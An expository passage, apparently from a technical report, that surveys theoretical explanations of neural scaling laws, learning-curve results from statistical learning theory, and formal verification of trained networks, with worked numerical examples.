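| 1 million | 100 | 16.5% | 0.329 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 7.4% | 0.147 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 3.3% | 0.066 |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | 1.5% | 0.029 |

A tenfold increase in parameters lets the model learn ten times as many skills, but the added skills are so much rarer that the excess loss only falls to 45% of its previous value. The result is a power law because the third step assumes one. Some of the other assumptions matter less. For example, if missing a rare skill carries a larger penalty than missing a common one, the curve is still close to a power law.

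The model also predicts how loss falls with data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, the number of skills it can learn from D examples is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1), or 0.26 when α is 0.35.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly. The exponents matched the theory less well. The exponent for training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes.

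The evidence from language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes instead of only one. Either most predictions draw on several skills, contrary to the second step, or models learn skills gradually, contrary to the first. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

They also tried to measure the frequencies of skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would change the model's parameters in similar ways during training. Group size fell with rank as a power law with exponent 1.24. In the theory, this exponent equals one plus the exponent for loss, which they had measured as 0.083, so it should be about 1.08. They count this as rough agreement because their method is uncertain by at least 0.2, but that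 is more than twice the loss exponent they wanted to confirm. A loss exponent of 0.35 would imply 1.35, which fits their measurement just as well.

### Sudden skills and a smooth total

Michaud and colleagues assumed that networks learn skills abruptly. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer. The network has to learn a sum of many components:

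f(x) = a₁σ(v₁·x) + a₂σ(v₂·x) + a₃σ(v₃·x) + …

The input x is a long list of independent random numbers. Each v is a direction in the space of inputs, σ is a fixed function, and each a is the strength of a component. Training adjusts the network's parameters after every example and never reuses an example.

At the start, each hidden unit points in a random direction, so it hardly lines up with any component. Let u be the squared cosine of the angle between a unit and the component it will learn, so that u is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. For one choice of σ, u grows at a rate of about 8au². The growth is very slow while u is small, and the solution is

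u(t) = u₀ / (1 − t/T), with T = 1/(8au₀)

If u starts at 0.001, it reaches only 0.002 at half of T, 0.01 at 90% of T and 0.1 at 99%. The formula stops applying when u is no longer small, but the unit then lines up with the component very quickly. The loss from this component stays nearly constant until about time T and then disappears.

The network learns stronger components first, because T is inversely proportional to a. Suppose component p has strength 1/p and all units start equally well aligned. The network then learns component p at a time proportional to p, and the loss drops by an amount proportional to 1/p². The remaining loss is proportional to 1/(p+1)² + 1/(p+2)² + …, which is about 1/p, so it falls in inverse proportion to time. Learning component 10 removes about a tenth of the remaining loss, but learning component 1,000 removes only about a thousandth, so the later steps are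 too small to see on a graph of the total loss.

Much of the proof shows that several units don't learn the same component. Once one unit has learned a component, that component no longer contributes to the error, so it stops attracting other units. The proof requires perpendicular components, unstructured inputs and very small initial parameters. Ren and colleagues also assume that the strengths of the components follow a power law. They have proved the counterpart of the first step in the quantization model, but not of the third.

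The result shows that loss can fall smoothly while some abilities appear suddenly in the same network, so the two findings described earlier do not conflict. But a forecaster cannot use the smooth curve for total loss to predict when a network will learn a particular skill. In the table above, the network with 100 million parameters has learned 10,000 skills, and the next one would lower its loss by about 0.000002. Even an excellent forecast of the loss, accurate to within 0.001, could be off by the combined effect of more than 400 further skills.

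With a perfect forecast of the loss, a forecaster could work out how many skills a network has, but not which ones. To predict the model size at which a particular skill will appear, the forecaster must also know the skill's rank. Michaud and colleagues suggest estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. In the example, an error of a factor of two in this estimate would make the forecast model size wrong by a factor of about 1.7, which is tolerable. Nobody knows how to make such an estimate for something like repairing a large program, which probably depends on many skills of different ranks.

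### The same exponents without separate skills

A learner can follow a power law without learning anything suddenly. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, prove this for a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The inputs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, with a variance of i^(−a) in direction i, where a is greater than 1. The model receives N random mixtures of the inputs and learns one weight for each. It goes through D examples once, with steps that start at size γ and get smaller. Its expected squared error is

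σ² + Θ(1/N^(a−1)) + Θ(1/(γD′)^((a−1)/a))

Here D′ is D divided by its logarithm. The symbol Θ means that a term lies between two fixed multiples of the expression in brackets, so the theorem gives the rate itself and not just an upper bound.

The first term, σ², is the variance of random noise in the answers. It corresponds to the irreducible loss, since no model can predict noise.

The size term is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A model with N weights captures roughly the N directions with the most variance. The variance in the remaining directions adds up to about N^(−(a−1))/(a − 1), by the same sum as in the quantization model.

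The data term arises because training stops after D examples. Directions with little variance give a weak signal, so by then training has reached only about the (γD′)^(1/a) directions with the most variance.

Textbook theory includes a fourth term for the random errors that a model picks up from its particular examples. This term grows with the number of weights and causes the peak in double descent. Lin and colleagues show that it has little effect here, because a single pass barely changes the weights for directions that training has not yet reached. They call the term strictly smaller in order than the others, but by their own formula it can be as large as the data term. Even then, it would change the constants but not the exponents.

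Simulations agreed well with the theorem. For a = 1.5, the theorem predicts exponents of 0.5 for size and 0.33 for data, and the exponents fitted to the simulations were 0.54 and 0.34.

If a equals α + 1, the two exponents are α and α/(α+1), as in the quantization model. Ren and colleagues get the same pair when they choose the learning rate to suit the amount of data. They point out that their exponents match those of linear models, although the mechanism is different. A learner that improves gradually in every direction can therefore have the same scaling law as one that acquires its components in sudden jumps.

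The theorem also assumes a power law in the data, so it does not show that power laws are inevitable. Lin and colleagues also consider variances that shrink as 1/(i × (log i)^a). The size term is then proportional to 1/(log N)^(a−1). With a = 2, going from a million to a trillion parameters would halve this term, whereas under the power law it would shrink to a millionth.

### The dimension of the data

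*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) derives the exponent from geometry instead of frequencies. Photographs of a face may have a million pixels each, but if the face only turns from side to side and nods, they differ in two independent ways. Mathematicians say they lie on a surface, or manifold, with an intrinsic dimension of 2. Real images and texts vary in more ways, but probably in far fewer than their raw size suggests.

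Suppose a network divides a manifold of dimension d into small cells and approximates the right answer in each cell by a linear function. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many cells, and so about 2^d times as many parameters. If the answer varies smoothly, the error in each cell falls to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. Excess loss is then proportional to N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Cutting excess loss to a sixteenth therefore takes 16 times as many parameters in four dimensions and about a trillion times as many in forty.

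Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks. They varied the dimension d by changing the teachers, and measured it independently of the exponent. The results confirmed the theory. They also tested the formula on image classifiers and GPT-type language models.

The tests on real data are less conclusive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some of the datasets were small. According to *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma and Kaplan measured the dimension of the networks' internal representations, particularly in the last hidden layer. Researchers cannot use a dimension measured in a trained network to predict the exponent before training.

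For language, the estimated dimension also depends on the fitted formula. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found implies that text has about 53 dimensions, while the refitted Chinchilla exponent implies between 11 and 12. The estimates differ partly because only the Chinchilla formula subtracts an irreducible loss.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the theory to the amount of data. In one experiment, they merged an image classifier's categories into broader ones, and the exponent for data did not change. This supports the idea that the inputs matter more than the task.

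### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) generalise the quantization model. They allow a network to learn a pattern partially, and they define a frontier that separates the mostly learned patterns at the start of the list from the mostly unlearned ones after them. The loss then depends on how fast the frontier advances. They assume it advances as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and measures how efficiently a network uses its parameters. For data, they use the probability that a pattern never occurs in the training set. If γ is 1, the exponents match those of Michaud and colleagues.

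Zou and colleagues call a frontier sharp if the width of its blurred zone becomes negligible compared with the frontier's position. Their formula for data does not meet this definition. If pattern frequencies fall as the 1.5 power of rank, the rank at which patterns are 90% unlearned is always about eight times the rank at which they are 10% unlearned. The power law still holds because the blurred zone widens in proportion to the frontier's position.

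They also offer an explanation of why Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues gave different advice about model size, which is that different resources were the bottleneck. However, as described earlier, differences in method account for most of that disagreement.

Another explanation is based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list it among the candidate explanations and credit it to a 2025 paper by Liu and others. In a space of m dimensions, the squared cosine of the angle between two random directions averages 1/m. If excess loss came mainly from interference between overlapping features, doubling a network's width would therefore halve the excess loss. In networks whose depth grows in proportion to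 their width, N grows roughly as the cube of the width, so the exponent for N would be about 1/3, close to the 0.35 in the refitted Chinchilla formula.

*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore, September 2026) proposes a mechanism that needs no power law in the data. The mechanism comes from the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Language models use softmax to choose the next token. They also use it in attention, the part of a Transformer that selects which earlier tokens to draw on. To put nearly all the probability on one option, the network must give that option a score far above the others.

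The argument can be followed with a single number, β, for the overall size of the scores:

1. When β is large, the remaining errors come from inputs for which the two best options nearly tie. The share of such inputs is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss.
2. Training increases β at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. The slope of 1/β is proportional to 1/β², so the larger β is, the more slowly it grows.
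3. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to 1/β² increases as the cube root of training time.
4. The loss therefore falls as training time to the power of −1/3.

Eight times as much training doubles β and halves the excess loss. The argument assumes that near ties occur and that the network has already learned which option should score highest, so only the size of the scores still has to grow. Liu and colleagues prove the first step for a wide class of loss functions, so a softmax in the middle of a network can slow down the whole network.

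In the Pythia models, they found that the scores in some attention heads grew roughly as the cube root of training time and that the loss fell with an exponent close to 1/3. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents of 0.037 to 0.06 for training time in the same family. The results probably differ because the two studies treated irreducible loss differently. If excess loss makes up 15% of the total and falls with an exponent of 1/3, the total falls with an exponent of about 0.05.

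The mechanism explains the effect of longer training, and therefore of more data when a model trains on each token only once, but not why larger models have lower loss.

### What could tell the explanations apart

All these accounts can produce a power law, so the existence of one is no evidence for any of them over the others. The exponents are more informative. The table shows what the accounts predict for data if the exponent for size is 0.35:

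| Account | What must follow a power law in the data | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | How often predictions need each skill | 0.26 |
| Linear regression | The variance of the inputs in each direction | 0.26 |
| Shallow network with a tuned learning rate | The strengths of the components | 0.26 |
| Dimension of the data | Nothing | 0.35 |
| Softmax | Nothing | 0.33, whatever the exponent for size |

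Michaud and colleagues compared their prediction with exponents from earlier studies and found the results too messy to support or contradict it. They noted that the Chinchilla exponents were slightly closer to their formula than to the rule that both exponents are equal. But Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected the Chinchilla fit, raising the exponent for data from 0.28 to 0.37, which is much closer to the last two rows of the table.

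A second comparison supports the same conclusion. With exponents of 0.35 and 0.26, the best model size would grow as the 0.43 power of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.50, partly with methods that do not use their formula.

This is evidence against the simplest versions of the first three accounts, but adding one adjustable constant can make them fit. Zou and colleagues' version with γ at about 0.60 reproduces both refitted exponents exactly. Measuring γ independently would make their account easier to test.

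The first three accounts agree on both exponents, so the total loss cannot distinguish them, but the loss on individual tokens might. If skills are discrete, the loss on some tokens should drop suddenly at a similar model size in every training run. A drop in a single run could be noise, and Michaud and colleagues suggest repeating the runs with different random seeds. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) predicts instead that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Its model includes the quantization model as a limiting case. In other cases, the loss depends on how well a network can approximate the data distribution, as in the theory of Sharma and Kaplan.

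Researchers could also remove many of the rarest patterns from both the training text and the test text. If pattern frequencies set the exponent, the loss should then fall more steeply. Under the softmax account, the exponent for training time should stay at 1/3, as long as near ties remain.

### The case for a future theory

Simon and colleagues, who include Michaud, argue that a scientific theory of deep learning is already taking shape. They expect it to resemble mechanics in physics, with equations that predict averages over a whole network rather than individual parameters. They cite five kinds of evidence: simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly, simpler behaviour in the limit of very large networks, empirical laws such as scaling laws, a growing understanding of training settings, and similarities between networks trained differently.

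Some of this evidence is strong, including the evidence on the size of training steps. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss with curvature c, a step of size η multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots so far that the distance grows. In experiments that used the whole training set for every step, the sharpest curvature of the loss rose to about 2/η and stayed there. Theorists have since explained how training stabilises itself at this value, and their equations closely match the paths of real networks. Theory has also helped developers transfer training settings from small models to large ones.

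These successes give some reason to expect an explanation of scaling laws too, but Simon and colleagues do not claim to have one. They write that they "still do not know" why loss falls as a power law or what sets the exponent. They compare the situation to physics, where Kepler and others found regularities long before anyone could derive them from deeper principles.

They propose testing any explanation by whether it can predict the exponents from measurements of the data, the network and the training method before anyone trains the models. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings, although they mention recent progress.

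## Which learning curves statistical learning theory permits

Most derivations of scaling laws rely on detailed assumptions about the data, often including a power law. Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of learning from examples, and its guarantees need much weaker assumptions. Its simplest problem is classification, in which a learner receives n correctly labeled examples, each drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and then has to label new examples from the same distribution. The learning curve is the learner's error rate as a function of n, averaged over all the training sets it might have received.

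### No free lunch

Suppose each input is a list of answers to 20 yes-or-no questions, all 1,048,576 possible lists are equally common, and each list has a label of 0 or 1. If the labels follow no pattern, examples give no information about the labels of other lists. After 100,000 random examples, a learner has seen about 9% of the lists. On the other 91% it can do no better than guess, so its error rate is about 45%.

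No-free-lunch theorems show that no learner can be guaranteed to reduce its error at a particular rate on every distribution. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives a version from a 1996 textbook by Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi. For any learner and any curve that falls to zero, there is a distribution with no mistakes in the labels on which the learner's average error after n examples is at or above the curve for infinitely many values of n. This holds even for a curve like 1/log₁₀ n, which is still at 11% after a billion examples. Some learners do eventually approach zero error on every such distribution.

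The no free lunch theorem allows some learners to do better than others on real data. Suppose the label copies one of the 20 answers, and the learner has to find out which. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so after ten examples the chance that any of the 19 wrong ones is left is below 2%. Maleki and colleagues count it among the central lessons of modern statistics that a large number of dimensions is rarely the real obstacle if the data have a simple enough structure. The success of language models is therefore compatible with the theorem, but any guarantee about them has to assume something about text.

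### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues assume only that the correct labels follow a rule from a known class, which can be any collection of rules. They study how fast the error can fall with the number of training examples, n, when the learner is designed for that class and must work for every distribution that fits it. They prove that the best possible rate for any class of at least three rules is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow, which rules out a best rate of 1/n², for example.

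Every finite class can be learned at an exponential rate. In the example with 20 candidate answers, a learner that picks any candidate consistent with its n examples has an average error of at most 19/2ⁿ⁺¹, and each further example halves this bound.

The 1/n rate occurs when a learner has to find a cut-off on a continuous scale. Suppose it sees exam marks labelled "pass" or "fail" and has to work out the pass mark, which is 40 out of 100. It uses the lowest mark that it has seen pass. If marks are spread evenly and can have any number of decimals, this is too high by about 1/n of the scale on average. If all marks are whole numbers, the learner is exactly right as soon as one example has a mark of 40, and the chance that none does shrinks exponentially:

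| Examples | Average error, any decimals | Average error, whole marks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.57% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.00004% |

If the class contains every possible rule, the no-free-lunch theorem applies and the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

Bousquet and colleagues show that the rate depends on a game in which an opponent keeps naming inputs whose labels are not settled by the earlier answers. With a continuous scale, the opponent can keep naming the middle of the remaining gap forever, whatever the answers are. With whole marks, the gap soon closes and the game must end, so the rate is exponential. The rate is arbitrarily slow if the opponent can also keep going forever by naming one input, then two at once, then three and so on, with every combination of labels still possible each time.

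Learning theorists call the 1/n rate "linear", although its gains shrink as examples are added. In the column for decimal marks, the first 90 extra examples raise accuracy from 90.9% to 99.0%, and the next 900 raise it only to 99.9%.

The older PAC theory ("probably approximately correct") gives guarantees for the worst distribution at each number of examples n, which can make learning look slower than it is. Suppose a learner has mastered everything except one whole mark, which a share p of candidates get. Its average error is p(1 − p)ⁿ, because it gets that mark wrong until it sees an example of it. For any fixed p, this error falls exponentially as n grows. But the worst p changes with n. It is 1/(n + 1), which gives an error of about 0.37/n, so the worst-case guarantee falls only as 1/n.

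A guarantee for each fixed distribution can still allow very slow learning. An exponential rate means that the error after n examples is at most C × e^(−cn), where the constants C and c can depend on the distribution. If c were 10⁻¹⁵, this bound would barely fall over the first trillion examples. The theorem does not establish how large c is for real data.

Other researchers have extended the result to conditions closer to those of language modelling. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) proves that the same three rates apply to any fixed, finite set of labels, such as a vocabulary of tokens. Text is also noisy, since the same words can have different continuations. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke (2026) studies noisy data with two labels and finds four possible rates for the excess error: exponential, nearly exponential, faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily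 slow.

These are rates for the best learner, and a simpler one may do worse. In *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, Hanneke and Xu (2025) studied the method of choosing the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. With noisy labels, the nearly exponential rate is never the best rate this method guarantees. Bousquet and colleagues describe classes for which an exponential rate is possible, but some learners that fit every training example perfectly are arbitrarily slow even without noise.

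In the refitted Chinchilla formula, the data term has an exponent of 0.37, so it shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. Classification error could follow such a curve forever only in the arbitrarily slow case, which guarantees no particular curve. The comparison is loose because these theorems are about how often labels are wrong, while Chinchilla's loss depends on the probabilities the model assigns to tokens.

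### When more data makes a learner worse

A learner's average error can also rise with more data. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, give an example with a single parameter. The learner predicts y = hx and chooses the slope h that minimises the squared error on its examples. Nearly all examples have x = 0.1 and y = 1, which a slope of 10 fits exactly. One in 100,000 has x = 1 and y = 1, which requires a slope of 1. Averaging over all possible training sets gives:

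| Examples | Average squared error on new data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00082 |
| 10 | 0.00088 |
| 100 | 0.00101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00088 |

Going from 1 example to 100 raises the average error by 24%. With 100 examples, the chance that one is the rare kind is about one in a thousand. That example pulls the slope down to 5.5, so the learner predicts 0.55 for the common input instead of 1, a squared error of 0.20. If the learner had only one example and it were the rare kind, the squared error would be higher, at 0.81, but this is a hundred times less likely. With thousands of examples, the common kind outweighs the rare one and the average error falls again.

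Loog and colleagues prove that for several standard learners, including least squares and linear classifiers, and for every training-set size, there is a data distribution on which one more training example raises the average loss. Double descent cannot explain this, because the increase can happen with far more examples than parameters. A mismatch between the training and evaluation losses cannot explain it either, because the learners are judged by the same loss that they minimise in training.

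The loss used for language models can also rise with more data. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) describes a learner that estimates how often a coin lands heads. Before any flips, it gives heads a probability of one half. If the coin is fair, this is already the best prediction, with a loss of 0.693. After one flip, the learner gives a probability of two thirds to the side that came up, and its average loss rises to 0.752. The loss then gradually falls with more flips.

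When a learner minimises one measure and researchers judge it by another, more training examples can make its results permanently worse. Viering and Loog describe classifiers whose error rate is lowest after a limited number of examples and never gets that low again. Developers also train language models to minimise loss and judge them by test accuracy, but this permanent decline occurs only when the correct rule is not among those the learner can choose.

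Stronger assumptions can rule out cases where error rises with more data. Loog and colleagues showed that extra data can worsen an estimate of a normal distribution's variance if the data are not normal. Sellke and Yin (2025) prove in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* that when the data are normal, more data always improve predictions on average. Versions of GPT-5.2 Pro found all the proofs, and Sellke and Yin checked them.

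### Making a learner that never gets worse

A learner that ignores its data never gets worse with more data, but it doesn't improve either. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi conjectured in 1996 that any learner that approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution must sometimes get worse as it receives more data. Pestov (2022) disproved this in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* by constructing a learner that approaches the lowest possible error on every distribution without ever getting worse.

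Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues (2022), in *Monotone Learning*, then proved that any classification method can be converted into one whose average error never rises with more data. Two earlier papers, *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) and *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020), had achieved this only with high probability. The conversion has three parts:

1. It trains the original learner on larger and larger portions of the data.
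2. It compares each new classifier with the current one on held-out examples, and switches only if the new one is better by a set margin.
3. It gives a random answer a small share of the time, and this share shrinks as the data grow.

The algorithm answers at random some of the time to offset mistakes in comparing classifiers. It compares them on a limited sample of held-out examples, so it will occasionally switch to a worse one, which would otherwise raise the average error. With two labels, it answers at random 1% of the time when it has 2,500 held-out examples and 0.5% of the time when it has 10,000. With 10,000, the chance of switching to a worse classifier is at most 0.5%. The algorithm reverses a classifier's labels if that works better on held-out data, so a bad switch is at worst like switching to random guessing. Answering at random half a percentage point less often offsets the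 error that bad switches could add.

The conversion requires a large amount of data. The theorem only guarantees that the converted learner roughly matches the original trained on between a thirtieth and all of the same data, with an added error of up to a constant times √(log n / n). Kam (2023), in *Towards a Linear-Data Monotone Wrapper Algorithm for Machine Learning Algorithms*, calculates that the conversion can use about 86% of the examples for checking instead of learning. In a simple problem with three equally common labels, the converted learner needs at least 38,229 examples before it can replace its starting guess, even if the alternative makes no mistakes.

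The proof also covers only error measured as the share of wrong labels, so the theorem does not apply to language-model loss. Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues leave open whether a similar conversion exists for other measures and whether a converted learner can keep an exponential rate.

### From more data to larger models

The theorems above concern the amount of data, but model size has a similar gap between what is possible and what training achieves. If one class of networks contains another, the lowest achievable loss in the larger class is no higher than in the smaller one. For example, a network with extra units can reproduce a smaller network if all the connections from those units are set to zero. This argument requires one class to contain the other, which is not generally true of networks with 6 wide layers and networks with 48 narrow layers.

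Training may still choose a worse member of the larger class. For example, a model that always gives heads a probability of one half has a loss of 0.693 on a fair coin. A model that can learn any probability has the same lowest achievable loss, but its average loss after one flip is 0.752.

Viering and Loog report a classical formula for the loss added by estimating parameters from limited data. For certain learners with plenty of data, the average loss is about H + d/(2n), where H is the loss of the best model in the class, d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.05 for 1,000 parameters and 0.10 for 2,000, so doubling the size helps only if it lowers H by more than 0.05. The Chinchilla formula has no term that grows with model size, possibly because its models went through their data only once, which limits this added loss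 in Lin and colleagues' theorem.

A developer can train a small and a large model and keep the one that predicts held-out text better. This helps the developer avoid keeping a larger model that predicts worse, but it does not ensure that the larger model will predict better.

General theory thus guarantees neither a power law nor steady improvement, and learning curves vary in shape in practice. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, where standard formulas fitted 86 learning curves well. An exponential fitted best in 64 cases and a power law in 13. The regularity of language-model loss must therefore come from the data and the training method. Experiments show that both matter. Hestness and colleagues found very different exponents for text, speech and images, and Lourie and colleagues found no scaling law in their small models until they carefully tuned the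 training settings.

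## Proofs about one trained network

A theorem about a class of learners has to hold even for the worst member. But once a network is trained, its parameters are fixed, and researchers can try to prove something about that network alone.

### What a proof can be about

A network with fixed parameters is a mathematical function, so an exact statement about its outputs on a specified set of inputs is either true or false. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual form of the problem: given a network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, show that no input in the set produces an unsafe output.

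If the set of inputs is small, we can run a model on every input instead of writing a proof. For example, running a model on the 300 problems of FrontierMath, with any randomness in its answers fixed, establishes its score on them. Proofs become useful when there are too many inputs to try, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph.

Before anyone could prove that a model can do research, someone would have to specify the tasks, the tools, the time allowed and a rule for judging the results. A proof about the network cannot cover the judgements of human experts, because those judgements do not follow a mathematical function. If a computer program judges the results instead, a proof could show that the model's work will pass the program's checks, but not that work which passes them is good research.

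### Why verification is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied 45 small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each network receives measurements of the drone and a nearby aircraft, and either advises the drone to turn or reports that it is clear of conflict. The paper proved, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. This does not prove that the aircraft will never collide, because that also depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft fly.

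The networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. If we knew which units were passing on their numbers and which were giving 0, the network would reduce to simple linear equations, and standard methods could settle the question quickly. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units in each of these networks.

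Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a given input violates the property, but no known method can find such an input or rule one out, for every network, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. Particular networks can be much easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' algorithm could ignore many of a network's units, which let it handle networks with 300 units, while earlier tools for this purpose had managed 10 to 20.

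The best current verifiers avoid checking most of the combinations by calculating limits on the network's output. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two hidden units. The first unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. Each unit outputs at most 1, so the sum is at most 2. This limit is correct but loose, because the two units are never positive together and the true maximum is 1. If the verifier splits the input range at zero, a different unit outputs 0 in each half, and the limit drops to 1. Verifiers keep splitting until the limits are tight enough to prove the property, they find a violation, or time runs out.

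### The largest networks verified by 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compare 13 verifiers on thousands of properties. The table shows some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN:

| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Shown to be false | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
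| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier (ResNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Some properties of the collision-avoidance networks from Katz and colleagues originally took days to check or were not settled. The three best tools of 2026 settled all 186 properties within a limit of about two minutes each.

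VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, but Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,900 times as many parameters. Each property of VGG-16 also covers only one photograph. It guarantees that small changes to the photograph, from a single pixel to all 150,528 pixel values, will not make the network misclassify it.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers have about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, yet 77 of their properties remained unsettled. Transformers contain operations more complicated than ReLUs, such as softmax. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because the organisers of the transformer test had removed properties that a basic method could prove.

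Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. That result calls for caution because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tests, and the transformer test contained few false properties that could have exposed a mistake. Verifiers can have bugs, and eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or reported a violation without a valid example of it. Many also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require verifiers to supply proofs that other software can check.

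Text causes a further problem because words, unlike pixel brightness, can't change by a small amount. In the test of sentence classifiers, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The verifier then checks every point in a box that encloses several rewordings of the sentence. This box may contain points that correspond to no sentence, and it may leave out other rewordings. The proof covers only the small classifier that receives the numbers, not the language model that produced them.

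*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) obtains some results for a whole language model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 small. These results hold for small changes to the numbers that represent a given input. *Veriphi* (2026) describes BEAVER, a verifier that systematically searches the texts a language model could write. It handles rules that, once broken, stay broken however the text continues. For instance, if a text must not contain a telephone number and its first line contains one, the verifier can reject every continuation at once.

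Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note that standard verifiers must fit all their calculations on a single graphics processor, and they adapt methods from model training to spread the work over several. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes current methods as applicable only to small networks but predicts that researchers will be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

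### Shorter proofs through understanding

Most verified properties concern small regions of input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues instead proved how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, differing only in random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers' average accuracy was 99.92%.

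There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Ten numbers instead of four would give about 10¹⁸ inputs, and ten tokens of text from a vocabulary of 50,257 would give about 10⁴⁷. A proof for a larger problem therefore has to use some knowledge of how the network works.

Gross and colleagues found that their networks assign more attention to larger numbers and then copy the number that receives the most. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. With the inputs 10, 12, 39 and 40, the number 40 receives about 77% of the attention and 39 almost all the rest. With 39, 39, 39 and 40, the three smaller numbers together get 47%, so the margin between 40 and the rest is much narrower.

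They used this knowledge to shorten the proof:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat parts of the network separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The "simpler inputs" contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this design is right on all the simpler inputs related to a given input, it is also right on that input. Checking only the simpler inputs cuts the number of operations about four million-fold and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

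The next proof takes the worst case for each part of the network separately, instead of checking every combination of three numbers. The result can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part contributes 5 when an input is 0 and nothing when it is 1, while another contributes nothing when it is 0 and 5 when it is 1. The total is always 5, but adding the separate minimums gives 0. The refinement in the table moves everything that depends on the shared input into one part before taking the minimums, which gives the full 5 in this example.

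Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that the shorter proofs tended to use more understanding of the network. They measured understanding by how many values the explanation leaves open. This number falls from about a billion when the computer tries every input to a few thousand in the shortest proofs. The guarantees were also tighter for networks that matched the simplified explanation more closely.

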